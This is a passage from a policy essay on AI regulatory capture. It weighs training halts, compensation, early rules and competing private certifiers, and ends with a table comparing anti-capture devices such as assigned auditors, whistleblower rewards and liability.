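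A rule can apply equally to every developer above the same threshold, including foreign developers that sell in the country. But matching limits inside China would still need inspections.

**Compensation.** During a halt, a government could rent idle chips for medical or safety research. This would be expensive, and developers might buy more chips just to collect the payments, so the government should pay only for chips ordered before it announced the scheme. No AI law has included such a scheme.

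Limits on AI face less opposition from investors if they are announced before data centres are built. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and loses its value evenly over five years. A halt that made it useless after one year would destroy $8 billion of investment, while one announced before construction would destroy none. But lawmakers must pass early rules while the danger is less obvious and voters care less. Developers given long notice might also rush to train their largest models before the limit applied.

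### Would a weaker regulator be safer?

Some sceptics of regulation think the best protection against capture is to give regulators less power. If an agency's permission to train a model is worth $50 billion, companies will spend heavily to influence the agency, and politicians will want to control it. Ball also argues that a central regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes letting several private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies would compete on cost and standards, with safeguards against a race to the bottom.

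The sceptics are right about the power to decide which companies may train large models, because an agency with that power can make a favoured company very rich. An agency that must apply the same limit to every developer has much less to offer any one of them. Companies would still want to weaken the limit, but reducing the agency's power would not solve that problem, because a weak agency would be easier to influence than a strong one.

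Ball's competing certifiers could also recreate the old audit market in Gujarat, where auditors won customers by being cheap and lenient. There too, the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate, but the false reports continued. Lawmakers could keep Ball's competing private bodies but have the government assign and pay them. His scheme would still be voluntary, however. Developers might adopt safety practices that cost less than the legal protection is worth, but none is likely to volunteer for a halt.

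### The devices compared

| Device | Route it closes | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors whom an agency assigns, pays and checks | Shopping for a lenient auditor | Strong for pollution in Gujarat; untested for AI | Few developers and evaluators; danger is hard to measure |
| Assessors inside companies | Withholding information | Early pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI | Companies can narrow or end access unless a law prevents it |
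| Public interest groups with legal rights | Private deals between regulator and company | Mostly theoretical | Groups can be captured; more people hold secrets |
| Well-paid government experts | Information capture | Indirect; pay seems to need monitoring | Cost, and competition for staff |
| Waiting periods between jobs | Promises of future employment | Little direct evidence | Puts off experts |
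| Whistleblower protection and rewards | Hiding known dangers | Many suits against defence contractors | Baseless suits and leaks |
| Public log of contacts | Secret lobbying | Reveals access in Brussels; no sign that it stops influence | Someone must read it and act |
| Automatic triggers and strict deadlines | Delay and selective enforcement | US environmental laws, for deadlines | False alarms; lawmakers can change them |
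| Federal floor and several venues | Winning everything in one place | Illinois passed audits after California's veto | Overlapping rules; costly for advocates |
| Liability | Pressure on regulators and legislators | Tobacco lawsuits | Comes after the harm, which may exceed a company's assets |
| Ladder of penalties | Structural power | Suggestive data from Australian regulators | Officials may never climb it |
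| Discretion only to tighten | Lobbying to loosen rules | None for AI | A captured agency can do nothing |
| Narrow scope and equal treatment | A united industry | The chemical industry's acceptance of two treaties | Loopholes; needs verification abroad |
| Compensation and early action | Resistance from investors | None for AI | Cost; a rush before the limit |
| Competing private certifiers | Capture of one powerful regulator | None for AI; Gujarat's old system is a warning | Developers choose whether to join |
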